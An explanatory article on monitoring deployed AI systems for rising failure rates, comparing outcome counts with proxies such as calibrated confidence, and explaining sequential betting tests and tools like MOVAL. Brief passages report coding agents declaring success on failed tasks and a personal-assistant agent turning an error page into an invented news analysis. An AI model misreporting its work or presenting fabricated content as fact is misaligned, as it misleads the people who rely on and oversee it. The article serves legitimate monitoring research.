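# Monitoring deployed AI systems for failure: observed outcomes or the model's own signals

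## What a deployment monitor does

Deployment monitoring checks whether an AI system in use still works as well as it did when its developers tested it. An AI system can keep returning well-formed answers at normal speed while more and more of them are wrong, because its accuracy depends on data that keep changing after release. This is harder to notice than a failure in ordinary software, which tends to stop responding or return an error. Operators therefore run a simpler program alongside the system, called a monitor, that raises an alarm when too many cases fail. A case is a single prediction, an answer to a question, or a whole run of an agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps). A case fails when people judge its result wrong or harmful by a standard they fixed in advance.

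That standard has to come from outside the monitor. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitor as a system that flags output that breaks expectations, and leaves human users to specify those expectations. In one of the paper's examples, developers may train a program that recommends treatments on records from several hospitals. A hospital with its own protocols may need different recommendations, so output that is a success elsewhere can be a failure there.

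### Stream, statistic, threshold, response

A monitor has four parts: a stream of cases, a statistic computed from them, a threshold, and a response. The simplest statistic is the share of failures in a window of the most recent cases. When the statistic crosses the threshold, engineers investigate, or the operators retrain the model, go back to an older version, or hand the work to human staff.

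Suppose a system normally fails in 2% of cases, and its operators will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. At some point the rate rises to 8%, but nobody notices at the time.

Suppose the monitor examines cases in windows of 100 and raises an alarm when more than five in a window have failed. The healthy system averages two failures per window, but the count varies by chance. If cases fail independently, the binomial formula gives a false alarm in about 1.5% of windows. After the change, the average is eight failures, and the monitor raises an alarm in about 82% of windows. With windows of 200 cases and an alarm above ten failures, the two figures become roughly 0.25% and 93%.

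One of the two main quantities operators use to judge a monitor is its false-alarm rate, the probability that it raises an alarm during a stated period even though the failure rate is within the limit. For example, over 1,000 healthy cases, a monitor that checks ten separate windows of 100 has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, while one that checks five windows of 200 has a little over a 1% chance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) set a stricter standard by bounding the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

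Detection delay is the number of cases, or the time, between a harmful change and the alarm. The larger window has a longer delay. Just after the change, a window that slides forward one case at a time still holds mostly old, healthy cases, and its expected share of failures reaches 5% only when half of its cases are new. That takes 50 cases with a window of 100, and 100 cases with a window of 200. *Explainable Runtime Dependency Tracking for AI-RAN Conflict Monitoring* (2026) found the same trade-off in a monitor for conflicts between programs that control radio networks, where larger windows tended to reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

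Neither quantity is easy to measure in the field. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that nobody can count false alarms without independent labels that show which cases failed. It adds that an alarm that leads someone to step in and prevent a failure is not false, even though no failure occurs.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, divides the work more finely, into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Observing supplies the stream, defining and detecting cover the statistic and the threshold, and the other three stages together make up the response in the four-part description. In these sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, but finding the cause still falls largely to people who read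 logs and inspect individual cases.

### Outcomes and proxies

Monitors differ most in the data they use to compute their statistic. An outcome is a success or failure established by a label, a check or an event in the world. A proxy is a substitute signal available without the true outcome, such as the model's confidence, disagreement between two models, or a score from another model acting as judge. An outcome-based monitor counts established failures, while a proxy-based monitor raises alarms from proxies alone. Proxies appeal to operators mainly because of label delay, the time between a case and the moment its true outcome is known.

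For a classifier that screens card payments, the outcome is whether a payment was fraudulent. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, says the bank learns this days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) places confirmation at the end of the dispute, which can be later still. Proxies, such as the fraud score itself or a change in the spread of scores since last month, are available immediately.

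The operator of a diagnostic model that reads scans can monitor more than one outcome. A laboratory result can confirm that the disease was present. Whether acting on the diagnosis helped the patient is a broader question, and the answer may take months or years to emerge. While waiting for outcomes, the operator can use proxies such as the model's confidence and how closely current scans resemble those in its training data.

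The outcomes of a coding agent's work arrive at different times. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers of a code base review and then merge or reject. Automated tests can give results within minutes. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and by human developers, and found that the median wait for a first human review was one to four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code. Kraishan also followed merged changes for 90 days and found that maintainers reverted, or undid, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin and 11.5% of those by humans. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about today's agents. Reverts are also a slow and imperfect measure of failure. The study identified them by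 the message attached to them, and a maintainer who quietly rewrites bad code leaves no such message. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists the length of follow-up among the choices that every study of this kind has to make and that may change its conclusion.

The most convenient proxy for a coding agent's success is its own closing message that the task is done. That message can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies runs in which an agent declares success on a task that failed. Hardware checks can also miss failures. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot grasps the wrong cup while every indicator of system health stays normal.

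Confidence deserves separate treatment, because under one condition it converts directly into a failure rate. It is the probability of being right that a model assigns to its answer, which an operator can read from the model's output probabilities or ask the model to state in words. The condition is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. For a calibrated model,

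expected failure rate = 1 − average confidence.

If the system in the example stays calibrated, its average confidence falls from 98% to 92% after the change, and the operators could calculate the 8% error rate without any labels. If confidence stays at 98% while accuracy drops to 92%, the model is no longer calibrated, and the same calculation still gives an error rate of 2%. Solozobov regards this as the central weakness of confidence-based performance estimates, since some of the changes that cause failures also destroy calibration.

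### Changed inputs and changed answers

Which monitor could detect the rise from 2% to 8% depends on what caused it. One possible cause is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose the fraud classifier errs on 1% of domestic payments and 11% of foreign ones. With 90% domestic traffic, its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If the bank then buys a travel-card business and the domestic share drops to 30%, the rate becomes 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%. The overall rate rises because more of the payments are foreign, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind of payment hasn't changed.

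Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Suppose 6% of payments are tiny purchases at petrol stations, which the classifier always approves, so far correctly. Criminals then start testing stolen cards with the same kind of purchase, and these completely replace the honest ones. The amounts, places, times and classifier scores look the same as before, but the classifier is now wrong to approve any of that 6%, so its failure rate rises from 2% to 8%.

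Either change can also be harmless. If customers start to pay by phone and the classifier errs on 2% of those payments, as it does on all others, the inputs change but the failure rate doesn't. If the petrol-station trick affects 0.5% of payments instead of 6%, the failure rate rises to 2.5%, which is still well below the limit. Drift can even lower the failure rate, if the kinds of payment that the classifier used to block by mistake become fraudulent.

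For this reason Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the distinction worth an alarm is between harmful and benign shifts, whatever their type. A harmful shift raises the failure rate by more than a set tolerance. In their notation a shift is benign as long as

R_T ≤ R_S + ε,

where R_S is the failure rate on data like those used for development, R_T the rate in deployment, and ε the tolerance. In the running example R_S is 2% and ε is three percentage points, so 8% is harmful. The two authors trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, testing for a 10% rise in its error. Several distortions changed the images plainly enough for anyone to see. Only one, which moved the digit within the frame, did consistent harm, and to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the lot. An alarm for any change in the inputs would have gone off for distortions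 that hardly mattered.

A monitor can also miss a real failure. Solozobov explains that covariate shift can be detected without labels, because the inputs themselves change, but that detecting concept drift requires outcomes. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, input drift is among the properties that operators monitor most often, but concept drift is monitored in only two of the 94 sources.

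### Changing rates and clustered failures

The 1.5% and 82% above assume that failures are independent of one another. Real failures often aren't, and people easily mistake dependence between failures for a change in the failure rate.

A system is non-stationary if its failure rate changes over time. The system in the example is non-stationary because its failure rate rises from 2% to 8%. Its cases may still be independent, just as coin tosses remain independent when someone swaps in a more biased coin. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate this situation by drawing each case independently and changing the mix of cases after every 200.

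Failures are dependent when they make one another more likely or share a cause, so that they come in clusters. Suppose documents reach a system in batches of ten that share a template, and each batch has a 2% chance of failing entirely and otherwise succeeds entirely. Any single document still fails with probability 2%, so the rate is constant and within the limit. But a window of 100 documents now holds ten batches, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. One failed batch puts ten failures in the window, twice what the threshold allows. The false-alarm rate per window therefore rises from 1.5% to about 18%, although the system is no worse.

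It can be hard to tell from a single record whether the failure rate has risen or one fault has caused several failures. Ten failures in one afternoon, for example, may all come from one bad template.

### Three positions

Existing methods divide along these lines. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) sort techniques for detecting concept drift into two groups. Methods based on the error rate track accuracy or precision, so they detect a loss of performance directly, but they need true labels. Methods based on the data distribution compare recent data with older data and need no labels, but the shifts they find may not affect performance. To measure performance, most studies compare predictions with true labels. Where labels are missing, some use the model's uncertainty, some run an auxiliary model trained for the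 same task and look for disagreement, and others train another model to predict errors.

Nearly half of the studies in the 2025 review use methods that need no true answers. Of the rest, more need some true answers than need all of them. The popularity of methods that need no true answers is weak evidence of their quality. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and most of those 45 are vendors' pages or other unreviewed material. Only nine of the 78 evaluate their monitor in live production.

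One position is to count outcomes, because only a confirmed failure shows that the system is failing. Another is to watch proxies, because they cover every case at once and can give warning before the outcomes arrive. A third is to determine the outcomes of a few cases and use them to correct the proxies for the rest.

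## The case for counting observed failures

An outcome-based monitor measures what the operator wants to know. A bank runs a fraud classifier to stop fraudulent payments and let legitimate ones through, and the failure rate measures how well the classifier does that. A change in the inputs or in the model's scores matters to the bank only if it changes the failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that needless alarms cause delays and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

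Many changes in the data are harmless. *McUDI* (2024) examined two datasets for predicting failures of computing jobs and disks, and counted how many input features changed from one batch to the next. The number of changed features had no clear link to whether the model got worse, and some batches labelled as drift had fewer changed features than healthy ones. In the job data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution, caught about 90% of the drifting batches but also flagged nearly all of the healthy ones.

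Some detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from the same census data that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms that is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases and on 29 days with batches of 100. With 250 cases or more, it almost never did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, so much of the problem comes from a poor match between detector and batch size rather than from input monitoring itself. The problem is still common in practice. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers complained most often about alerts that fire while the model performs adequately. Some teams silence these alerts and can then miss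 a real drop in performance.

True labels don't solve the problem if the test is built to detect any change. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether cases still behaved like independent draws from a single source, using scores based on the true labels. When the data had already shifted before the first case, the test raised no alarm because the new cases were consistent with one another, even though accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than in development. The test also responded similarly to a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and one that damaged it.

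Counting observed failures also requires no theory of why the system fails. A proxy-based monitor depends on an assumption about how failures show up, which can stop holding when the system changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent's telemetry, such as response times, tool errors and the wording of each step. The researchers calibrated it on one small language model and then used it on another with matched tasks and tools. Its score for ranking failed runs above healthy ones was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. When they recalibrated it on the second model, the ranking score rose to 0.885. A limit on the share of failed tasks would not have needed recalibration, because the standard for a failed task is the same for both models.

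*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures of a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs in daily use, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. In one, an error page got into the agent's stored data, and the agent turned it into a plausible news analysis about a crisis at the company Hugging Face. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. That figure doesn't measure how often automated checks miss failures in general, because all the incidents come from one system and Wu included only those during which the checks kept passing. But the incidents show that someone who judges the results can catch a failure that no engineer thought to write a check for. However, the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and they couldn't be counted until someone found them.

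### The fixed window and repeated looks

The simplest outcome-based monitor is the larger window from the running example: 200 cases, with an alarm at 11 or more failures. If cases fail independently with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm in one window is

P(alarm) = Σ C(200, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to k = 200,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 200 cases fail. The sum yields the two figures given earlier, 0.25% at a failure rate of 2% and 93% at 8%.

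Those figures are good for a single window, but a monitor checks many windows. Over fifty successive windows, or 10,000 cases, a system whose failure rate stays at 2% has about a 12% chance (1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁵⁰) of setting off at least one false alarm. The chance is higher if the window slides forward one case at a time, because the monitor then checks far more windows.

The 12% also depends on the failure rate being exactly 2%. The operators in the example tolerate anything up to 5%, so an alarm at a steady 5% is false as well, and at that rate 42% of windows set one off. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive:

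| Failures needed for an alarm | At least one false alarm in fifty windows, at 2% | At least one false alarm in fifty windows, at 5% | Alarm in one window, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12% | almost 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 4% | almost 100% | 88% |
| 22 | almost 0% | 2.4% | 8% |

A threshold of 22 failures is the lowest that keeps the risk of a false alarm over fifty windows below 5% for a system exactly at its limit. With that threshold, the operators would wait about 2,500 cases on average to learn of the rise to 8%. One reason is that the count restarts at zero in each window. Fifteen or sixteen failures in 200 cases are weak evidence of a rise. The same share in window after window would be strong evidence, but a fixed-window monitor doesn't combine results across windows.

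An ordinary significance test does not allow the obvious remedy, which is to let the data accumulate and test them again as each case arrives. Its 5% false-positive rate holds only for a single test, at a sample size the researcher chose beforehand. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted tests of accumulating trial data raise that rate to nearly 20%. More tests raise it further. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero and tested the data after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The conventional test declared an effect at some point in about 35% of the 1,000 simulations. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the false-positive rate tends to 100% if the testing continues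 forever.

McPherson also found that, with ten planned looks, a corrected threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall rate at 5%. *Let Them Peek* (2026), from Meta, applies this approach, called group sequential design, to online product experiments. Such designs suit experiments with a planned end. A deployed system usually has no planned end, so its monitor needs a guarantee that covers any number of looks. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, had already sought such a guarantee for people who keep watching an experiment's dashboard and may act on it at any moment.

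### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the method that makes this possible in terms of gambling. Imagine a gambler who doubts the claim that the failure rate is at most 5%. She starts with 1 unit of money and, before each case, places a bet that pays if the case fails. The odds are set so that she cannot expect to profit if the claim is true. If she grows rich anyway, that is evidence against the claim.

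After each case, her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − 0.05),

where *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the size of her bet, which she must choose before she learns the outcome. Suppose she chooses λ = 0.63. A failure then multiplies her wealth by 1.6, and a success multiplies it by about 0.968. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 2% she loses about 2% of her wealth per case on average, and at 8% she gains about 2%.

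The monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20. If the claim is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If her wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, she could stop playing whenever it got there, and her average wealth would exceed 20 × 5% = 1 unit, the amount she started with. That is impossible, because no plan for when to stop can produce an average profit from bets that are fair or worse. The argument holds however often she checks her wealth, so the operators can check after every case.

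The multipliers in the example are likelihood ratios. A failure is 8/5 = 1.6 times as likely at a failure rate of 8% as at 5%, and a success is 92/95 = 0.968 times as likely. Ramdas and colleagues explain that betting according to this ratio makes wealth grow fastest when the alternative, here 8%, is true. After 400 cases with 32 failures, the gambler holds about 25 units and the alarm has gone off. On average, a system that fails at 8% from the start sets off the alarm after roughly 400 cases. The window with a threshold of 22 needed about 2,500, and its protection against false alarms covered only fifty windows. The comparison favors betting in one respect, since a long good record before the change would reduce the gambler's wealth and delay the alarm.

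In practice no one knows the new failure rate in advance. The gambler can adjust λ as she goes, as long as she uses only earlier outcomes.

The same game also yields an estimate of the failure rate. Imagine a separate gambler betting against each candidate rate *m*, instead of one betting against 5%. After each case, each gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(z − m). The lowest candidate rate whose gambler's wealth has not yet reached 20 is a lower bound on the true rate. In the example, 32 failures in 400 cases put that bound above 5%. Recomputing the bound after every case produces a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, here 95%, however often one looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas take their betting-based bounds from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

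### Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for a harmful shift

The gambler in the example bet against a fixed limit of 5%. Operators often have no such limit and want to know whether the system fails more often in deployment than it did in testing. This means comparing two unknown failure rates, which Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to do.

They begin with two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε  (any shift is benign)

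H₁: R_T > R_S + ε  (the shift is harmful)

As before, R_S is the failure rate in development, R_T is the failure rate in deployment and ε is the tolerance. When the mix of cases keeps changing, there is no single R_T, so the test is about the running risk, which is the average expected failure rate over all cases since monitoring began. H₀ becomes the claim that the running risk never exceeds R_S + ε.

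The developers know R_S only from a test sample, so they next compute an upper bound on it. Suppose the system in the example failed on 20 of 1,000 test cases. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate may be higher, and an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.1% that is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook formula that does not account for how little the outcomes vary, gives 6.3% for the same data. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the alarm line would then be 9.3%, above the 8% that the monitor is supposed to catch. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer bounds that adapt to the variance.

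The developers compute a lower bound on R_T and update it as outcomes arrive. This bound has to come from a confidence sequence because the monitor checks it repeatedly. The upper bound on R_S doesn't need one, because the developers calculate it once from a sample of fixed size.

The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U_S + ε,

where L_t is the lower bound on the deployed failure rate after *t* cases and U_S is the upper bound on the rate in development. In words, even the most favourable reading of the deployment data has to look worse, by more than the tolerance, than the least favourable reading of the test data.

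False alarms are rare because they can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If the shift is benign and both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U_S + ε, so the alarm condition cannot hold. The upper bound is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and the lower bound is wrong at some time with probability at most δ_T. The probability that either is wrong is at most δ_S + δ_T, because the sum counts every possible error at least once. To keep the total at 5%, the two authors would normally give 2.5% to each bound.

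This caution delays detection. With the binomial bound of 3.1% and a tolerance of three points, the alarm line in the example is about 6.1%. The gambler now has to reach 40 units, because her share of the error is 2.5%. Even with the best bet against 6.1%, she needs about 1,300 cases on average to detect a failure rate of 8%, compared with about 400 against a known limit of 5%. A larger test sample would shorten the wait, and so would a fixed limit, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow. An operator who can say in advance that accuracy must not fall below 80% does not have to estimate R_S.

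### What the test assumes

The loss on each case must be bounded, meaning it has a known minimum and maximum. A case that either succeeds or fails meets this condition, with a loss of 0 or 1. A loss measured in money might not, because a single enormous loss that has not yet happened could outweigh everything seen so far. Without further assumptions, no number of ordinary cases can rule that out.

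The cases must also be independent, which they are not when failures cluster. Someone has to supply the true outcomes, which may arrive late or for only some of the cases.

On the other hand, the cases don't have to be identically distributed. Next week's payments may differ from this week's, and the fraud rate and the habits of criminals may change at the same time. The operators also don't have to decide whether they face covariate shift or concept drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas regard this as a main advantage of their test, since each of these categories rules out changes that happen in practice. They point out that during an epidemic, a disease may become more common while its symptoms also change.

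This freedom restricts the choice of lower bound. The betting-based confidence sequence described above assumes that all cases share one failure rate. When the rate changes, the two authors instead use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which covers an average of varying rates.

### Experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas first confirmed that checking an ordinary bound repeatedly makes it exceed its permitted error rate. They simulated sequences of up to 1,000 outcomes with a true average of 0.6 and computed two lower bounds, each with a permitted error rate of 10%. One used the usual normal approximation and the other used betting. Both stayed within 10% when checked once, at a fixed sample size. When they checked the bounds at every new sample size as each sequence grew, the error rate of the normal-approximation bound soon passed 10%, while that of the betting bound stayed within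 it.

They also tried to repair the ordinary bound by dividing the 10% among the looks, with each look getting a smaller share than the last. This works, but the corrected bound was lower than the betting bound at every sample size, so a monitor built on it would take longer to raise an alarm. The correction is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. If the bound is wrong after 500 cases, it is probably wrong after 501 as well, but the correction adds the probabilities of the two errors as if they never occurred together.

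Their main simulation used label shift, a change in how common each class is. The classifier had to separate two overlapping groups of points. In development, 25% of points belonged to the second group, and the classifier was optimal for that mix. Their formula implies error rates of about 6% on the first group and 33% on the second, or 12.7% overall. The classifier therefore performs worse as the second group grows. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the shift becomes harmful when the second group makes up about 44% of cases.

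The two authors tried 20 deployment mixes, from 10% to 90%, and ran each one 250 times with 2,000 cases per run. The tests detected stronger shifts more often and after fewer cases, and the tests that used betting-based bounds detected the most shifts. All versions had difficulty catching shifts just past the harmful point. With 1,000 development cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimated error rate, which put the alarm line near 20%. An error rate of 19% would therefore rarely set off an alarm, even though it is harmful by the stated definition. In a further simulation, the second group grew in steps from 25% to 85%, and the test based on the running risk consistently detected the harm.

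Podkopaev and Ramdas used images to test which visible corruptions damage a trained network. In the experiment on handwritten digits described earlier, they used images from the MNIST-C dataset in batches of 50 and repeated each run 50 times. Clean images set off no alarm, and neither motion blur nor a zigzag line drawn across the digit did consistent harm. Moving the digit within the frame did cause harm, and they found the same result in all five networks they trained to check that it wasn't specific to one.

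For CIFAR-10-C, a set of small colour photographs, the system listed possible labels for each image and failed if the list omitted the correct one. The developers had tuned it to fail on at most 10% of images. The images were corrupted with artificial fog at three strengths, and the tolerance was five points. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. Tuning the system for a 5% failure rate made the lists longer, and the lighter fog then did even less damage.

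These results support the claim that visible change is a poor guide to harm, but they are less informative about detection in the field. The corruptions were artificial, and every image came with its label. The bad images were also present from the first case, so the experiments did not measure how long an alarm takes after months of good performance.

### Later tests and a real portfolio

Several later methods start from the same test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet against a fixed limit, as in the worked example, but they test the current failure rate rather than the average since the start. If a system fails at 2% for 9,000 cases and at 8% for the next 1,000, its running risk is 2.6%, which is within a limit of 5%, but its current rate is well above it. Their guarantee against false alarms requires each case's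 chance of failure, given everything that happened before, to stay within the limit, but it doesn't require the cases to be independent.

In one of their experiments, a program had to recognise images unlike those it was trained on, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. A plain running average, compared with the limit, followed the true error rate closely but raised too many false alarms. The betting-based tests kept false alarms within the promised rate but took longer to raise an alarm. Other researchers have recast the search for harmful shifts as change detection, as in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), or have added model predictions to the checked outcomes, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

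Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied tests of this kind to real outcomes, and the results complicate the claim that a count needs no theory. The data cover 1.3 million American mortgages from 1999 to 2025, and the models predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, and the number of early repayments can exceed the forecast even though the model still ranks borrowers as well as before. Xu therefore monitored both whether the overall level of the predictions was right and how strongly the model's scores were related to who repaid early.

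Monitoring began in January 2016. In January 2018, the monitor of the level raised an alarm both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The main test for a weaker relationship raised no alarm for either model, although a separate rule for detecting changes signaled a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018. If only the level is wrong, the team can adjust all the predictions up or down, but if the scores have become less informative, it has to review the model itself. A single count of wrong predictions would have shown that something needed attention, but not which of these problems the team had to fix.

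## The case for watching confidence and other proxies

Errors can accumulate while a monitor waits for outcomes. Suppose a bank's fraud classifier handles 1,000 payments a day, and the bank learns 30 days later which were fraudulent. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 8%, a monitor that needs 400 cases has them within ten hours, but their outcomes take 30 days to arrive. In that time the classifier makes about 1,800 more errors than it would have at the old rate. A monitor that uses the classifier's confidence would not need to wait for the outcomes.

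Proxies also take little work to collect. A model produces its confidence along with the prediction, whereas labeling a case may take a specialist's time. For some systems, such as those that produce credit scores or prognoses, even a specialist can't label the case yet because the outcome hasn't happened. Proxies are also available for every case, while operators often learn the outcomes of only some.

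### Estimating the failure rate from confidence

The formula given earlier for a calibrated model comes from adding up single cases. A case with confidence *c* fails with probability 1 − *c*, so the expected failure rate over *n* cases is

[(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)] / n = 1 − average confidence.

This holds even if the failures are dependent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

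Take ten cases with these confidences:

0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.72, 0.70

The ten confidences add up to 9.00, so the average is 0.90 and the expected failure rate is 10%, or one failure in ten cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is the product of the confidences, about 32%, so someone who checked all ten answers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no failures.

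Calibrated confidence can be more informative than the outcomes themselves. The classifier described earlier errs on 1% of domestic payments and 11% of foreign ones. If it reports 99% confidence for domestic payments and 89% for foreign ones, a monitor could raise an alarm when the expected failure rate over the last 20 payments exceeds 5%, which happens when at least nine of them are foreign. While 10% of payments are foreign, the chance of an alarm in any one window is less than 0.01%. After the foreign share rises to 70%, it is over 99%. For the monitor that counted failures, the corresponding chances were 0.25% and 93%, even with windows of 200 payments. It did worse because the number of failures in a window varies by luck even when the mix of payments doesn't, whereas average confidence here depends only on the mix.

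All of this depends on the classifier being calibrated in deployment, which calibration on the development data doesn't ensure. Suppose the classifier assigns 90% confidence to both hotel bookings and purchases in online games, but is correct on 95% of the bookings and 85% of the game purchases. If the two are equally common during development, the classifier is calibrated at that level of confidence. If game purchases then come to dominate, its accuracy falls towards 85% while its confidence stays at 90%. Concept drift can also break calibration.

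Neural networks are often badly calibrated to begin with. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and compared their average confidence with their accuracy on changed images. For small photographs in ten classes, altered with 95 kinds of artificial corruption, the two differed by an average of 32.6 percentage points, with confidence consistently too high.

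Developers can correct much of this with labelled data. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant so that average confidence equals accuracy on a labelled validation set, and keep it fixed in deployment. In the same experiment, the method reduced the average error from 32.6 to 6.5 points.

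### Counting cases below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a model's failure rate without treating its confidence as a probability. Developers choose a threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. In deployment, the estimated failure rate is the share of cases at or below the threshold.

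Suppose the ten cases above are the validation set, and one of the ten answers was wrong. The accuracy is 90%, so nine cases have to lie above the threshold, and 0.71 will do. The wrong answer need not be the one with confidence 0.70, since only the totals have to match. Now ten new cases arrive:

0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60

Three are below 0.71, so the estimated failure rate is 30%. Average confidence would have given 19%.

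The threshold helps when a model's confidence ranks its answers roughly correctly but is on the wrong scale. Suppose a network's confidence is 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. If half of its answers are wrong in deployment, its average confidence is still 97%, which suggests a failure rate of 3%. A threshold of 97% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones and give the correct rate of 50%. Real networks don't separate them so cleanly, so the estimate is accurate only if the number of wrong answers above the threshold still matches the number of right answers below it in deployment.

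A single threshold or temperature can also hide errors that cancel out. Li and colleagues point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when predicting a common class and underconfident when predicting a rare one. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier calls nine in ten lesions benign, with 92% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the rest malignant, with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its overall confidence and accuracy are both 89%, so it looks well calibrated. At a specialist clinic where it calls half of the lesions malignant, its average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 85%, so confidence underestimates accuracy by eight points.

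MOVAL, Li and colleagues' software tool, addresses this by fitting a separate correction for each predicted class. It also includes an ensemble that averages the results of three estimation methods. The researchers tested it on the corrupted photographs, on a similar set with 100 classes, and on seven collections of skin-lesion images from institutions that had supplied no training data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

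| Method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| The same, with a threshold per class | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| MOVAL ensemble | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

An average error of three or four points is small enough to detect a collapse. It is less useful for the bank, which wants to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 8%, because the error is half as large as that difference. The ensemble's figures may also make it look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task.

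Accuracy was the easiest quantity to estimate, but a hospital may care more about sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the model detects) or precision (the share of its positive findings that are correct). Across the three classification tasks, the ensemble's estimates were off by an average of about 16 points for sensitivity and 24 for precision. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimate as only a rough indication when the positive class is very rare or its frequency has changed since validation.

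MOVAL's developers designed it for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol, and expect it to work best when the patient population and the meaning of the labels stay the same. They also state that no estimate from unlabelled data can be guaranteed to hold under arbitrary shifts. They advise sending cases for manual review when estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, when different confidence scores give very different estimates, or when the mix of predicted classes departs from that in the validation data. For severe shifts, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

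### A second model that predicts errors

MOVAL estimates performance but doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) aim for a guarantee like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, but for a monitor that receives no labels in deployment. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error from a case's inputs.

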